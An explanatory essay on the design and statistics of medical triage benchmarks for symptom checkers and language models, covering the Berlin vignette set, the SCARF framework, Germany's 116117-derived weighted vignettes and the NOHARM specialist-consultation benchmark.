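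A program that ignored the question and told everyone to see a doctor within the next week would be right in 30 of the 45 Berlin cases (66.7%), and its advice would be urgent enough in 43 (95.6%). The five language models of 2023 scored almost the same, averaging 67.6% for accuracy and 95.6% for safety. On Semigran's set, the same program would score 33% for accuracy and 67% for safety. A system that has learned only what most people need can therefore get a respectable score on a set with realistic proportions, so evaluators should publish this baseline next to their results.

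The mix of cases can even favor a dangerous rule. When Kopka and colleagues took the least urgent of a model's ten answers to each case, average accuracy rose by four percentage points. They warn that patients should not do this, because it could miss emergencies with fatal consequences. Only two of the 45 cases are emergencies, so missing them has little effect on the accuracy score.

Some of the apparent errors may also reflect disagreement about the right answer. All 22 models failed the same three self-care cases on every attempt. Linzmayer and colleagues had panels of five emergency physicians rate 362 messages from r/AskDocs on a four-level scale. The physicians disagreed too much on 133 of the messages, more than a third, for those to count as consensus cases. Two physicians who discuss a case until they agree will always produce an answer, but another pair might produce a different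 one. Imperial College London's *Clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers* reports that medical opinion on conventional vignettes also varied significantly between groups of physicians.

### Two emergencies

The worst mistake a triage system can make is to tell someone with a heart attack to wait, and the Berlin set offers two chances to observe a mistake of that kind. In 2023 the five language models gave ten answers about these two emergencies, and five were wrong. The same models scored 95.6% for safety. (The paper defines safety as the share of emergencies identified, but the published figures only fit a broader measure, the share of all cases in which the advice was urgent enough.)

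Suppose a system misses one of the two. Let p be the share of all emergencies that it would miss. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which the chance of one or more misses is only 2.5%:

1 − (1 − p)² = 0.025, so p = 1.3%.

The upper end is the value at which the chance of no more than one miss is 2.5%:

1 − p² = 0.025, so p = 98.7%.

If a system misses one of the two emergencies, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 1% to 99%. If it catches both, the interval still runs from 0% to 84%. Asking about each case ten times does not help much, because the answers still concern only two patients. This limits what we can learn from the 2026 study, in which all the models except GPT-5 recognised both emergencies in all 20 attempts. Kopka and colleagues report these intervals and urge caution. They still conclude that ChatGPT models may be effective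 at identifying emergencies, but they have to rely on other studies with more emergency cases to support this.

Even the proportion of emergencies is uncertain. Two of the 45 cases were emergencies. If the cases were a simple random sample, that count would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.5% to 15%.

The shortage follows from the theory. Brunswik told experimenters not to oversample improbable situations because he wanted to know how people manage in their normal surroundings. In 1969, the Swedish psychologist Mats Björkman proposed that samples should instead favour the situations that matter most for getting by in the real world. Dhami and colleagues think this dilutes the idea of representative design, and they are right if the aim is to estimate an average. But Björkman's version seems more useful for deciding whether a triage system is safe.

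A larger sample would also help. By the rule of three, showing that a system misses fewer than one emergency in 20 takes about 60 emergencies with no misses. At the Berlin rate of two emergencies per 45 cases, finding 60 would take about 1,350 finished cases, and the team would have to read about 6,900 posts to get them if it rejected posts at the same rate as before. The forum could supply enough posts, since it produced 5,388 of suitable length in two weeks. Rating 1,350 cases would take two physicians several weeks, but they could save most of that time if someone first picked out the posts that might be emergencies. In *AcuityBench*, the panels agreed that 42 of the 362 forum messages were clear emergencies.

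Test cases can also come from records of past mistakes. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) tested a symptom checker on real cases of incorrect triage that had been reported to the authorities. The checker was accurate in 91% of these cases and safe in 94%. Evaluators who use such records don't have to guess what might go wrong, but they can include only mistakes that somebody noticed and reported. They can also attach population weights to rare cases, as in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, the study of Germany's 116117 service. Another option is to have doctors write dangerous cases, as in a test of ChatGPT Health.

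### Forum posts and chatbot questions

Kopka and colleagues built their set for symptom checkers, so using it on ChatGPT assumes that people bring similar problems to a chatbot. There is some overlap. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, which is the decision the Berlin cases represent. But only about 11% of the health conversations in the Copilot data were about symptoms, so at best the set represents that part of chatbot use.

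People who post on r/AskDocs probably also differ from people who ask a chatbot. They are writing publicly, for a doctor, and expect to wait for a reply. Someone with alarming symptoms might well prefer a chatbot because it answers at once, so emergencies may be more common in chatbot conversations than on the forum. None of these studies compares the two groups directly.

Forum users also explain themselves at length, because they may get only one answer. The Berlin team rejected posts with too little detail, such as a single sentence about foot pain. Yet people do type such sentences into chatbots, and a good chatbot would ask a question back. A set of complete, single messages cannot test for this. *CARE-Bench* tests for it by revealing a patient's story in up to three steps. When the right response was to ask for more information, models told to be brief, safe and action-oriented did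 so only 33.5% of the time.

Patients also don't normally add the Berlin team's instruction, which tells the model to choose among three levels of urgency. Linzmayer and colleagues tested 12 models with and without this kind of instruction on cases with a clear answer. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate when it had to pick a level, with 85% correct and 7% undertriage. When it answered in ordinary conversation, a second model judged its advice not urgent enough in 26% of cases. Using patients' real wording is therefore less useful if the researcher adds an instruction that patients wouldn't.

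The posts are also public, often with physicians' replies underneath, and AI developers train their models on public text. Kopka and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should keep drawing new vignettes instead of relying on a fixed set, because once vignettes and their solutions are online, a model may have seen them in training or may find them by searching. Their own 45 cases have since become freely available, and the 2026 study used them again on models released more than two years after the posts appeared. The lack of improvement suggests that the models had not simply memorised the answers, though it cannot rule out some effect from earlier exposure. Withholding part of the test is more cautious. *CARE-Bench* keeps 61 of its 123 final test cases out of the public repository and gives them only to researchers who agree not to distribute them.

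### SCARF: name the use and the population first

Kopka and colleagues conclude that the standard practice should be to sample cases for each particular use instead of relying on a fixed set, even their own 45 cases. A researcher who asks whether emergency patients could have gone to a family doctor should sample emergency patients, and one concerned about unusual presentations should sample those. They still consider written vignettes useful for testing what happens when a single symptom changes.

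*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) turns this into a procedure, the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF). Before collecting any cases, the evaluator has to state the intended use, such as "self-triage decisions", and the population to which the results should apply. The evaluator then plans the sampling, and two panels of physicians should work out the correct answers separately and reconcile them. At least two people enter every case into every tool, choosing "not sure" when the case does not answer a question. The evaluator reports accuracy for each level of urgency as well as overall. Tools that do well go on to tests with users and eventually to a clinical trial, since correct advice is of little value if people misread or ignore it.

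Two parts of SCARF could make the shortage of emergencies worse. The first is the minimum size of 45 vignettes, which Kopka and Feufel justify on the grounds that one evaluator can manage that many. A set of 45 with the Berlin proportions would again contain two emergencies.

The other is a statistical clean-up, in which the evaluator removes cases that do not predict how well a tool does on the rest. Kopka and Feufel (2024) tried this method earlier on symptom checkers in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, and cut the Berlin set from 45 to 27 cases. Only one emergency remained, so an app's emergency score could only be 0% or 100%. The method did not work for the five language models because they had solved too few of the self-care cases. It is also awkward for safety testing, because a case that otherwise good systems get wrong will correlate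 poorly with the others, so the evaluator may discard it.

SCARF does allow a way around this, because it gives "emergency care decisions" as an example of a use. An evaluator can therefore declare missed emergencies a separate question, with its own population and enough cases to answer it.

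## Germany's 116117 service: 514 weighted cases from 3.2 million assessments

Nobody knows how many patients each of the 45 Berlin cases represents. The Central Research Institute of Ambulatory Health Care (Zi), also in Berlin, has tried to work out that number for its own cases, using records from 116117, the phone line and website for people in Germany who need a doctor soon but do not think their life is in danger. Staff go through a structured questionnaire with callers and with patients at some hospital reception desks, and online users fill in a version themselves. The software behind the questionnaire, SmED, then recommends how soon the patient needs care and where. In November 2026, Anja Seidel and three colleagues at Zi described in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* how they reduced a year of these assessments to 514 weighted vignettes.

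### From questionnaires to vignettes

1. They drew 50,000 of the year's 3,166,727 assessments at random. The clustering method they used compares assessments in pairs, and the full year would have meant about 5 trillion pairs instead of 1.25 billion.
2. A language model trained on German text turned the questions and answers in each assessment into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Texts with similar meanings get nearby positions, so vomiting with stomach pain lies close to nausea with cramps and far from a red eye. The researchers left out SmED's recommendation so that they could use it later as a check.
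3. Hierarchical clustering grouped the positions. It starts with 50,000 groups of one and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread around the groups' centres. The mergers form a tree, which the researchers cut at a level that left 593 clusters. A lower cut would have mixed fewer levels of urgency in each cluster, but doctors would have had many more vignettes to review.
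4. They kept the 498 clusters with at least 30 assessments. They also kept 16 smaller ones in which SmED had recommended an ambulance or an emergency room for every patient.
5. For each of these 514 clusters, they built one typical assessment by simulated annealing, a form of trial and error. The program starts from the real assessment nearest the cluster's centre, changes answers at random, and keeps changes that bring it closer. Early on it also accepts some changes for the worse, because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. A second round adds answers to as many questions as possible without moving far from the centre.
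6. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote up each typical assessment as a vignette, with instructions to include every answer and add nothing. The researchers checked 50 vignettes against 761 underlying answers and found one invented statement, four distorted ones and 24 omissions. Most of the omissions concerned the same opening question about acute danger to life.

One of the vignettes describes a two-year-old boy with fluid coming from his right ear, moderate pain and a temperature of 38.7 °C, who can still move his chin to his chest. He may not be a real patient, because 388 of the 514 typical patients are artificial. In the other 126 clusters, the typical patient is the nearest real assessment, unchanged. Up to this point, the procedure needs very little medical judgement apart from the decision to make an exception for emergencies.

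A vignette's weight is the number of sampled assessments in its cluster. The researchers sampled about one assessment in 63, so the median cluster, with 65 sampled assessments, represents roughly 4,100 assessments a year.

A simple random sample of 514 assessments would need no weights, but it would have less variety, which is the main benefit of clustering. It would miss any given cluster of 65 about half the time, and a cluster of 30 nearly three-quarters of the time. The gain in emergencies is smaller, since SmED rates 49 of the 514 typical patients as emergencies and a random sample would contain about 38. Still, 49 is far more than the two emergencies in the Berlin set.

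### What the cases cover

The 514 clusters contain 48,400 of the 50,000 sampled assessments, or 96.8%. The remaining 1,600 would correspond to about 100,000 assessments in the full year. Seidel and colleagues also compared the vignettes directly with all 3.2 million assessments, and found that 90.1% resembled at least one vignette and about 313,000 resembled none. The 90.1% figure is probably the more accurate estimate of coverage, because hierarchical clustering puts every assessment into some cluster, even if it fits badly.

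About 2,400 of the 50,000 assessments broke off before anyone had recorded a symptom, yet most of them count towards the 96.8% coverage. The largest cluster consists of 487 of these assessments, so the test case with the most weight has no age, sex or complaint.

In the published tables, SmED had rated 151 of the 1,600 assessments outside the clusters as emergencies, equivalent to about 9,600 a year. Among babies under nine weeks, 26% of assessments fell outside the clusters, compared with 3.2% overall. No vignette describes a baby aged five to eight weeks, although the service assessed 5,660 of them that year. The vignettes include 101 of SmED's 121 symptoms. Each of the other 20 occurred in less than 0.5% of the sample, but 0.5% of a year's assessments is almost 16,000.

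Even among the patients the clusters do cover, the weights change the mix.

| Share of assessments | Random sample | Weighted vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Aged 14–49 | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| Aged 9–13 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Emergency | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Care as soon as possible | 43.9% | 50.5% |
| Care within 24 hours | 29.9% | 30.6% |
| Care not needed within 24 hours | 14.0% | 7.7% |

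This happens because the typical patient chosen for a cluster usually resembles the majority but carries the whole cluster's weight. If 57 of 100 people with a sore throat are women, the typical patient will probably be a woman with a weight of 100, and the 43 men will not be represented. Children aged 9 to 13 are rarely a majority in any cluster, so they are almost absent from the weighted cases. That is unfortunate, because Czihal (2026) lists better questions for children among the improvements that SmED needs.

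The surplus of women may not matter much for some tools. Seidel and colleagues switched the recorded sex in every vignette without sex-specific content and ran it through SmED again. The recommendation changed for only three vignettes, all about urinary complaints. They could not do the same for age, because SmED's questions differ by age. Another tool's recommendations might depend on sex where SmED's do not.

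### The weighted failure rate

Suppose that cluster i contains wᵢ assessments and that the tool under test would fail on a share rᵢ of them. The number of failures in the cluster is wᵢrᵢ, so the failure rate over all clusters is

F = Σwᵢrᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ.

The evaluator does not know rᵢ, because the tool has seen only one vignette from the cluster. The weighted failure rate puts the result on that vignette in its place. With eᵢ equal to 1 if the tool fails on the vignette and 0 if it passes, the estimate is

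F* = Σwᵢeᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ.

An invented example with four clusters shows how much the weights can matter. Tool A advises people with sudden weakness in one arm, a possible stroke, to wait a day. Tool B gives the right advice for this symptom but sends everyone with a feverish cold to an emergency room.

| Cluster | Weight | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold with fever | 450 | right | wrong |
| Back pain | 350 | right | right |
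| Red eye | 190 | right | right |
| Sudden weakness in one arm | 10 | wrong | right |
| Unweighted failure rate | | 25% | 25% |
| Weighted failure rate | | 1% | 45% |

Tools A and B each fail on one vignette in four, so they tie if every vignette counts equally. With weighting, A fails in 10 of 1,000 sampled assessments and B in 450. Each sampled assessment represents 63 a year, so A would give dangerous advice to about 630 people a year, and B would send about 28,500 to an emergency room unnecessarily.

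Most people would not conclude that A is 45 times better. The evaluator can therefore give each error a severity sᵢ and calculate the average harm per assessment:

H = Σwᵢsᵢeᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ.

If a needless emergency visit has a severity of 1 and a missed stroke a severity of 100, A's average harm is 10 × 100 ÷ 1,000 = 1.00 and B's is 450 × 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.45. The cluster with 1% of the weight now decides the comparison. B has the lower average harm whenever a missed stroke is more than 45 times as bad as a needless visit. Doctors can say what delayed stroke treatment does to a patient, but how many needless visits are as bad as one missed stroke is partly a question of values. Needless visits also crowd emergency rooms, which harms people too.

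Kroll (2026), one of Seidel's co-authors, would put emergencies first without choosing such a number. *Zi-Überlegungen zum systematischen Vergleich von Ersteinschätzungssystemen*, a talk on comparing triage products, ranks five criteria by their importance for patient safety. The share of emergencies that a product catches comes first, and its accuracy on non-urgent cases comes last. But the talk's mock results table, filled with random numbers, also includes a total score, which can override that ranking. In the table, a product that catches 80% of emergencies scores 0.66, while one that catches 90% scores 0.65.

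The weights also make the result depend heavily on individual answers. An average emergency vignette has a weight of 60, so one wrong answer adds about 3,800 mishandled emergencies a year to the estimate. The evaluator would want to test several variations of that patient before publishing the estimate.

### One typical patient per cluster

The estimate F* differs from the true rate F by Σwᵢ(eᵢ − rᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ. It is exact if, within each cluster, the tool handles every patient correctly or fails every patient. Otherwise it is exact only if the errors in different clusters cancel. They probably won't, because the researchers deliberately built each case to represent the most typical patient in its cluster.

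Suppose a tool's advice is not urgent enough for 5% of the patients in every cluster, those with an odd history or a dangerous combination of drugs. The tool would advise all 514 typical patients correctly, so its measured failure rate would be zero, but it would mishandle almost 160,000 assessments a year. A rate of 5% would not be unusual. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, found rates of such undertriage between 2% and 17.2%.

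We can check the method on a program whose true result we know, such as one that ignores the patient and always answers "as soon as possible". This program would disagree with SmED on 56.1% of the random sample, but its weighted failure rate on the vignettes is 49.5%, which is 6.6 percentage points too low. Seidel and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the urgency of the typical patients and the average urgency of their clusters. This means that more urgent clusters mostly have more urgent vignettes, which is compatible with an error of this size.

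Drawing one real assessment at random from each cluster would remove the systematic error. The draw would sometimes include an unusual patient on whom the tool fails, and over many draws the weighted failure rate would average out to the true one. Drawing two patients per cluster would also make it possible to calculate a margin of error, but would require reviewing 1,028 cases. This is ordinary stratified sampling, and it seems better for estimating a failure rate than using an artificial typical patient. The disadvantages are that real patients' answers are harder to publish and often leave out details a doctor would need.

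*tinyBenchmarks* (2024), which shortens general AI benchmarks, also picks one example per cluster and weights it by the cluster's share, but it groups examples that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together. Such clusters come much closer to satisfying the assumption behind the formula. However, *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) warns that relying on the central example misses variation among the others, and proposes a correction based on how similar models performed on them. To group the German assessments by past performance, an evaluator would first need several tools' answers to thousands of them, along with a correct answer for each. Two patients can describe their symptoms in nearly the same words and need very different care, and clusters based on meaning are least reliable in such cases.

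### The software's own labels

The discussion of urgency so far relies on SmED's assessments, which emergency doctors often disagree with. Slagman, Bremicker and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of an Automated Decision Aid for the Further Referral*, tested a version of the software on 1,840 adults who had walked into two German university emergency rooms. Its recommendation on when and where to get care matched the treating doctors' in 19% of cases. It was more urgent in 66% and less urgent in 15%, and experts judged that it could have endangered 2.7% of the patients. Among those who could have waited more than a day according to SmED, the experts considered 13–17% potentially at risk.

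The version that patients fill in themselves may be worse. Krüger and Slagman (2026) report in *Selbsteinschätzung versus professionelle Ersteinschätzung* that it recommended emergency care for about 72% of a group of less acute walk-in patients, while an expert panel thought 22% needed it. Results for a related Swiss symptom checker were more encouraging. In *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, expert panels reviewed 2,543 patients and found no dangerous undertriage when all experts had to agree, and four cases when a majority was enough. All three studies took place in emergency centres, so error rates among callers to 116117 could be quite different.

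SmED's labels did not affect which assessments the program grouped together, but they influenced where the researchers cut the tree and which small clusters they kept. Suppose 20 patients with an unusual form of heart attack formed a cluster, and SmED had advised them all to see a doctor the next day. The cluster would be too small to qualify by size, and it wouldn't count as an emergency cluster because SmED missed the emergency. The procedure would discard these patients, although they are among the cases a safety tester would most want.

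Other emergencies never enter the data because staff often skip the questionnaire when a caller is obviously in danger, according to *Strukturierte medizinische Ersteinschätzung in Deutschland* (Zoch-Lesniak, Becker and colleagues, 2026), the official evaluation of SmED for 2025. That year 116117 received over 11.5 million calls, including repeat calls and people who hung up, and staff completed about 2.7 million assessments by phone. The ratio of assessments to calls ranged from 4.4% to 35.8% across the regional doctors' associations that run the service. The weights therefore describe the people who went through the questionnaire, with some regions counting for more than others. They represent chatbot users even less well than they represent 116117 callers as a whole.

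### Doctors rewrite the vignettes

Seidel and colleagues found contradictions in a preliminary medical review and left a full review for later. Schuster (2026) presented the first months of that work in June, in *Patienten-Vignetten als Referenzdatensatz zum Vergleich von Ersteinschätzungssystemen*. One vignette described a 41-year-old woman who had just given birth and was also in menopause. Another patient had four days of headaches after a fall earlier that day, and a third could not put weight on their legs but could walk and stand. Such contradictions can arise when a program combines answers from many patients into one vignette.

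The review took a lot of work, though far less than checking thousands of real conversations would have been. Rating a vignette took three to five minutes, so each doctor who rated the whole set spent 24 to 40 hours on it. Six doctors then rewrote 480 vignettes between March and May. Five doctors rated the new versions independently and took 293 of them (61%) to a panel to reach a consensus. The consensus will replace SmED's recommendation as the standard for judging other tools. This removes much of the problem with SmED's labels, but the set still lacks the patients who were dropped during selection.

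Rewriting also makes a vignette less representative of the cases its weight is based on. The original version of vignette 110 described a 37-year-old woman with severe neck pain and "paralysis and/or numbness" in one or both arms, because SmED records these symptoms as a single category. The doctors changed this to numbness or tingling in the left arm. The new version makes medical sense, but it leaves out the most alarming symptom of anyone in the cluster whose arm was paralysed. In vignette 248, the doctors turned flashes of light and a headache into a clear case of migraine and left out the patient's swollen eyelids.

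The team is aware of this, and Kroll lists a new weighting among the steps that follow the medical revision. Seidel and colleagues have already tried one possible method, which counts how many of the 3.2 million assessments resemble each vignette. Its weights had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the original ones. But this method also measures text similarity, so "numbness" and "paralysis" in the same arm will probably score as very similar.

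### Access to the records

The regional associations own the 116117 records. German social law allows them to use patient data for quality assurance, and the Zi processes the records for them under contract, with patients' names replaced by codes. Few evaluators have comparable records. A university team would need a legal basis and an agreement with the owners, and a chatbot company's conversations vary from user to user because they don't follow a common set of questions. England's NHS 111, Sweden's 1177 and Australia's Healthdirect also run national triage services and might be able to repeat the study. Everyone else will depend on the finished vignettes, which the Zi intends to publish.

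The same access creates a possible conflict of interest. The Zi has provided SmED to the associations since mid-2023, and it plans a public website that compares SmED's competitors. The vignettes contain answers to the questions SmED asks, so a rival tool that asks other questions may find no answer. Schuster reports that many vignettes omitted how an accident happened or whether the patient had already seen a doctor, because SmED does not ask about them for every symptom. The doctors have been filling such gaps by hand. The Zi plans to bring in outside specialists and medical societies before it publishes the set.

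## NOHARM: one hundred specialist consultations reviewed in depth

The Zi's doctors could rate a vignette in three to five minutes. NOHARM, short for Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine, uses much more expert time on far fewer cases. It covers 100 patients, with about 42 possible actions for each. Three physicians rated every action for benefit and harm, giving roughly 127 ratings per patient. Wu and colleagues, a team led by researchers at Stanford and Harvard, released the current version in mid-2026.

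The users also differ, because the cases are electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the medical record without seeing the patient. NOHARM therefore tests advice to doctors, and its results provide little evidence about how a system handles messages written by worried patients.

### From 4,356 consultations to 100

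Stanford Health Care had a database of 16,399 such consultations. Wu and colleagues kept the 4,356 that were recent and had a specialist's answer. They chose ten of the most frequently consulted specialties: allergy, cardiology, dermatology, endocrinology, gastroenterology, haematology, infectious diseases, nephrology, neurology and pulmonology. Three physicians then reviewed the doctors' questions and the specialists' answers and picked cases with enough detail and clinical significance. They aimed for 10 to 20 cases per specialty, on varied topics, and ended up with 149 candidates.

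Specialists reviewed each candidate independently. They considered whether the case was representative and whether the recommended care was appropriate and complete, and a single rejection excluded the case. The final set has ten cases per specialty. The other 49 candidates were left out, some because a specialist rejected them and others because their specialty already had ten cases.

So the selection starts with simple filters and then relies on judgement. Equal quotas give a specialty that receives a thousand consultations a year the same influence as one that receives a hundred. An evaluator who knew how many consultations each specialty receives could correct for that with weights, as with HealthBench Professional's difficult cases. The physicians' preference for clinically significant cases is harder to correct, because nobody knows how likely they were to choose any given consultation.

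### Changing the patient but not the problem

An unusual combination of age, illnesses and drugs can identify a patient even after names are removed. The three physicians therefore manually added, removed or changed details, such as laboratory values and earlier illnesses, that they thought had no bearing on the question.

Suppose a doctor asks about a rash in a 71-year-old retired pilot who has two rare diseases. The editor makes her 68, leaves out her job and replaces one of the diseases with high blood pressure, but keeps the question about the rash. If the treatment for the replaced disease reacts badly with the usual remedy for the rash, the editor has removed the most dangerous feature of the case, and will notice only if they know about the interaction.

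Patients with unusual histories are the easiest to recognise, so their cases probably lose the most detail in editing. Standard advice is also most likely to be wrong for these patients. Exact numbers can matter too, when a laboratory value is close to the treatment threshold. The specialists saw the cases only after this editing, so they could catch a contradiction but were unlikely to notice that a clue had been removed.

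After the review, the team made further changes to 61% of cases, either making small corrections to the recommendations or filling in missing details. A specialist answering a real consultation can look things up in the patient's record, but a system given a single written case cannot. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the added information may have made the cases easier for both models and physicians. They also present the missing context and distracting details of real consultations as an advantage of NOHARM, but the editing must have removed some of both. ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the project's instructions for developers who want to submit a system, calls the cases "reconstructed from real clinical cases", which seems the more accurate description.

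### A list of 4,249 possible actions

In a consultation, the doctor should usually do several things and avoid several others. To list these actions, Wu and colleagues asked eight language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, for appropriate and inappropriate recommendations in every case. The models produced 17,278 suggestions, many of them near-duplicates such as "order HIV blood test" and "order HIV screen". A physician merged the near-duplicates using two models and a manual check, which left 4,249 actions.

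A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, then gave 12,747 ratings, three for each action. The raters did not see one another's scores. Their nine-point scale combines the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, in which experts judge whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, with the World Health Organization's grades of harm.

| Rating | Judgement | Harm that the rating implies |
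|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inappropriate | Severe if the doctor does it |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Moderate if the doctor does it |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild if the doctor does it |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 7 | Appropriate | Mild if the doctor leaves it out |
| 8 | Appropriate | Moderate if the doctor leaves it out |
| 9 | Appropriate | Severe if the doctor leaves it out |

A harmful recommendation is an error of commission, and leaving out a needed one is an error of omission. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner has black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. Advice to take ibuprofen might get a 1, a change of diet a 5, and urgent assessment a 9. A system that suggests ibuprofen and omits urgent assessment has made one severe error of each kind. The scoring also allows for equivalent choices, so a system that recommends one of two equally good antibiotics is not penalized for omitting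 the other.

An error counts as severe only if all three raters gave the action the most extreme score, so ratings of 9, 9 and 8 make it moderate. This rule can exclude many truly severe errors. If each rater independently recognised a truly severe omission 80% of the time, all three would do so in only 51% of cases (0.8³). Real raters tend to recognise the same omissions, so the rule probably excludes fewer than this example suggests.

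The three ratings fell within a three-point band for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. That figure excludes the uncertain actions, which would presumably include one rated 2, 5 and 8, so the raters agreed less often across all actions.

The panel's work is worthwhile because evaluators can reuse its ratings. If each rating took a minute, which is only a guess, the panel spent about 212 hours. If 24 systems each answer NOHARM's 1,100 tasks once, they produce 26,400 treatment plans, and physicians would need 4,400 hours to read them at ten minutes each. With the ratings in place, evaluators can test a new system without physicians, and ARISE estimates that running a large model through the whole test costs $125 to $400.

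A fixed list may lack an action that none of the eight models proposed. A newer system could recommend something better or more dangerous than anything on the list, and its score would not change.

### What the automatic graders have to decide

Several language models compare each plan with the list. Their agreement with physicians was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, while physicians' agreement with one another was 0.78. On this measure, replacing the models with physicians would gain very little. But the score is an average, so a model could agree well with physicians on routine blood tests and still overlook whether a plan sends someone to hospital.

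The graders do well partly because they only have to decide whether a plan contains an action. The panel has already decided how much harm the action or its absence could do. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) regard the reliance on physicians as a limit on scale, so in *No-Harm-Jury* they have models judge harm as well. Five language models produced 99,715 scores, rating 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, from wrong information to loss of privacy. The median score decided each verdict, and the method used no physician ratings.

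The five models scored harm very differently. Gemma's scores for social harm were about twice the average of the five, while Qwen's scores for wrong information were only 0.4 times the average. Taking the median limits the influence of one outlier, but it does not help if most of the models miss the same medical error. One of the five, Ministral, had also generated the answers. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa flagged 13.4% of answers to one set of exam questions as critical, but without physicians' judgements it is hard to say what that figure means for patients. NOHARM's 100 cases are much less varied, but we know what its severe errors are.

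### Ten variants of every case

Wu and colleagues also wanted to know whether a system gives the same advice when someone describes the same problem differently. For each case, physicians chose ten changes that should not affect the correct recommendations, which produced 1,000 variants. For the patient with black stools, one change might be to mention an old knee operation or a recent holiday (these examples are invented). The ChatGPT Health study instead systematically combined several factors to see which ones changed the advice.

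The variants need little extra review because the original ratings still apply. A physician only has to confirm that the change is medically irrelevant. If physicians had rated every action again, 1,000 new cases would have required about 127,000 more ratings.

Every model performed worse on the variants, though clinical tools that look up medical sources before they answer lost less than general-purpose models. So a score on the original 100 cases probably overstates how well a system would do when doctors describe similar patients in their own way. But some of the drop could come from changes that were slightly relevant. For example, a holiday abroad makes some infections more likely, so a system that recommends an extra test because of it is not necessarily making a mistake.

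The variants add far less information about failure rates than the same number of new cases would, because they concern the same 100 medical problems. Results within a case had a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.85. With 11 versions per case, a correlation of 0.5 makes the 1,100 tasks equivalent to about 183 independent ones (1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.5)), and a correlation of 0.85 makes them equivalent to about 116 (1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.85)).

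Wu and colleagues published some of the cases and kept the rest private, so that developers could not train on the whole test. To check whether they could detect cheating, they let two models memorise the public cases. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems under test showed that pattern, and scores on the public and private cases had a correlation of 0.95.

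### Severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases

The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools. A plan counted as having potential for severe harm if it contained at least one severe error. The best system produced such plans in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would have the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. AMBOSS, which sells one of the clinical tools the team has tested, concludes that patient safety depends partly on "whether one is used at all". The 37% figure doesn't support that argument, because doctors without AI still act.

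The same paper has a better comparison, a randomised study with 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But physicians often left out valuable recommendations the AI had given them, and they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. In the cases where they used the AI, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it.

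Doing nothing involves no wrong action, so the 37% of cases where it fails should be those with at least one action that all three raters considered dangerous to omit. In the other 63 cases, a system cannot make a severe error of omission. Most severe errors are omissions, so the comparison between systems depends mainly on about 37 patients. If omissions caused four-fifths of the worst system's failing cases, it missed something crucial in about 20 of the 37. On the same assumption, the best system did so in about two.

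### Ten failures in one hundred

Suppose a system makes a severe error in 10 of the 100 original cases. If p is the estimated failure rate and n the number of cases, the usual approximation for the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.03,

or 4.1% to 15.9%. The exact method, which is better for small counts, gives slightly higher limits.

| Severe failures in 100 cases | Exact 95% interval |
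|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 25 | 16.9% to 34.7% |

The cases are enough to distinguish a system like the best one from a system like the worst, but they reveal little about which of two systems that perform similarly is better. Because all systems answer the same cases, comparing two of them depends only on the cases that one fails and the other doesn't. Suppose A fails ten cases and B fails five, including three that both fail. Then A alone fails seven and B alone fails two, and two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time by chance. Conclusions about a single specialty are even weaker. A system that handles all ten cardiology cases safely could still fail in up to 26% of similar ones.

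Companies have nevertheless used NOHARM to rank their products. Mullie (2026) announced his employer's ranking in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, although Wu and colleagues had found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools. In November, PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework* advertised a score of 88.6% on "NOHARM v2", against 86.2% for the best published competitor. These scores are based on so few patients that a gap of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance.

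### The cases that experts could not agree on

All these intervals assume that the 100 cases are a random sample of the consultations that matter. That assumption is doubtful because, under the unanimity rule for approving cases, a case on which good specialists disagree was unlikely to be included. It is unclear how common such cases are in ordinary consultations, but physicians disagreed on more than a third of the forum messages in *AcuityBench*.

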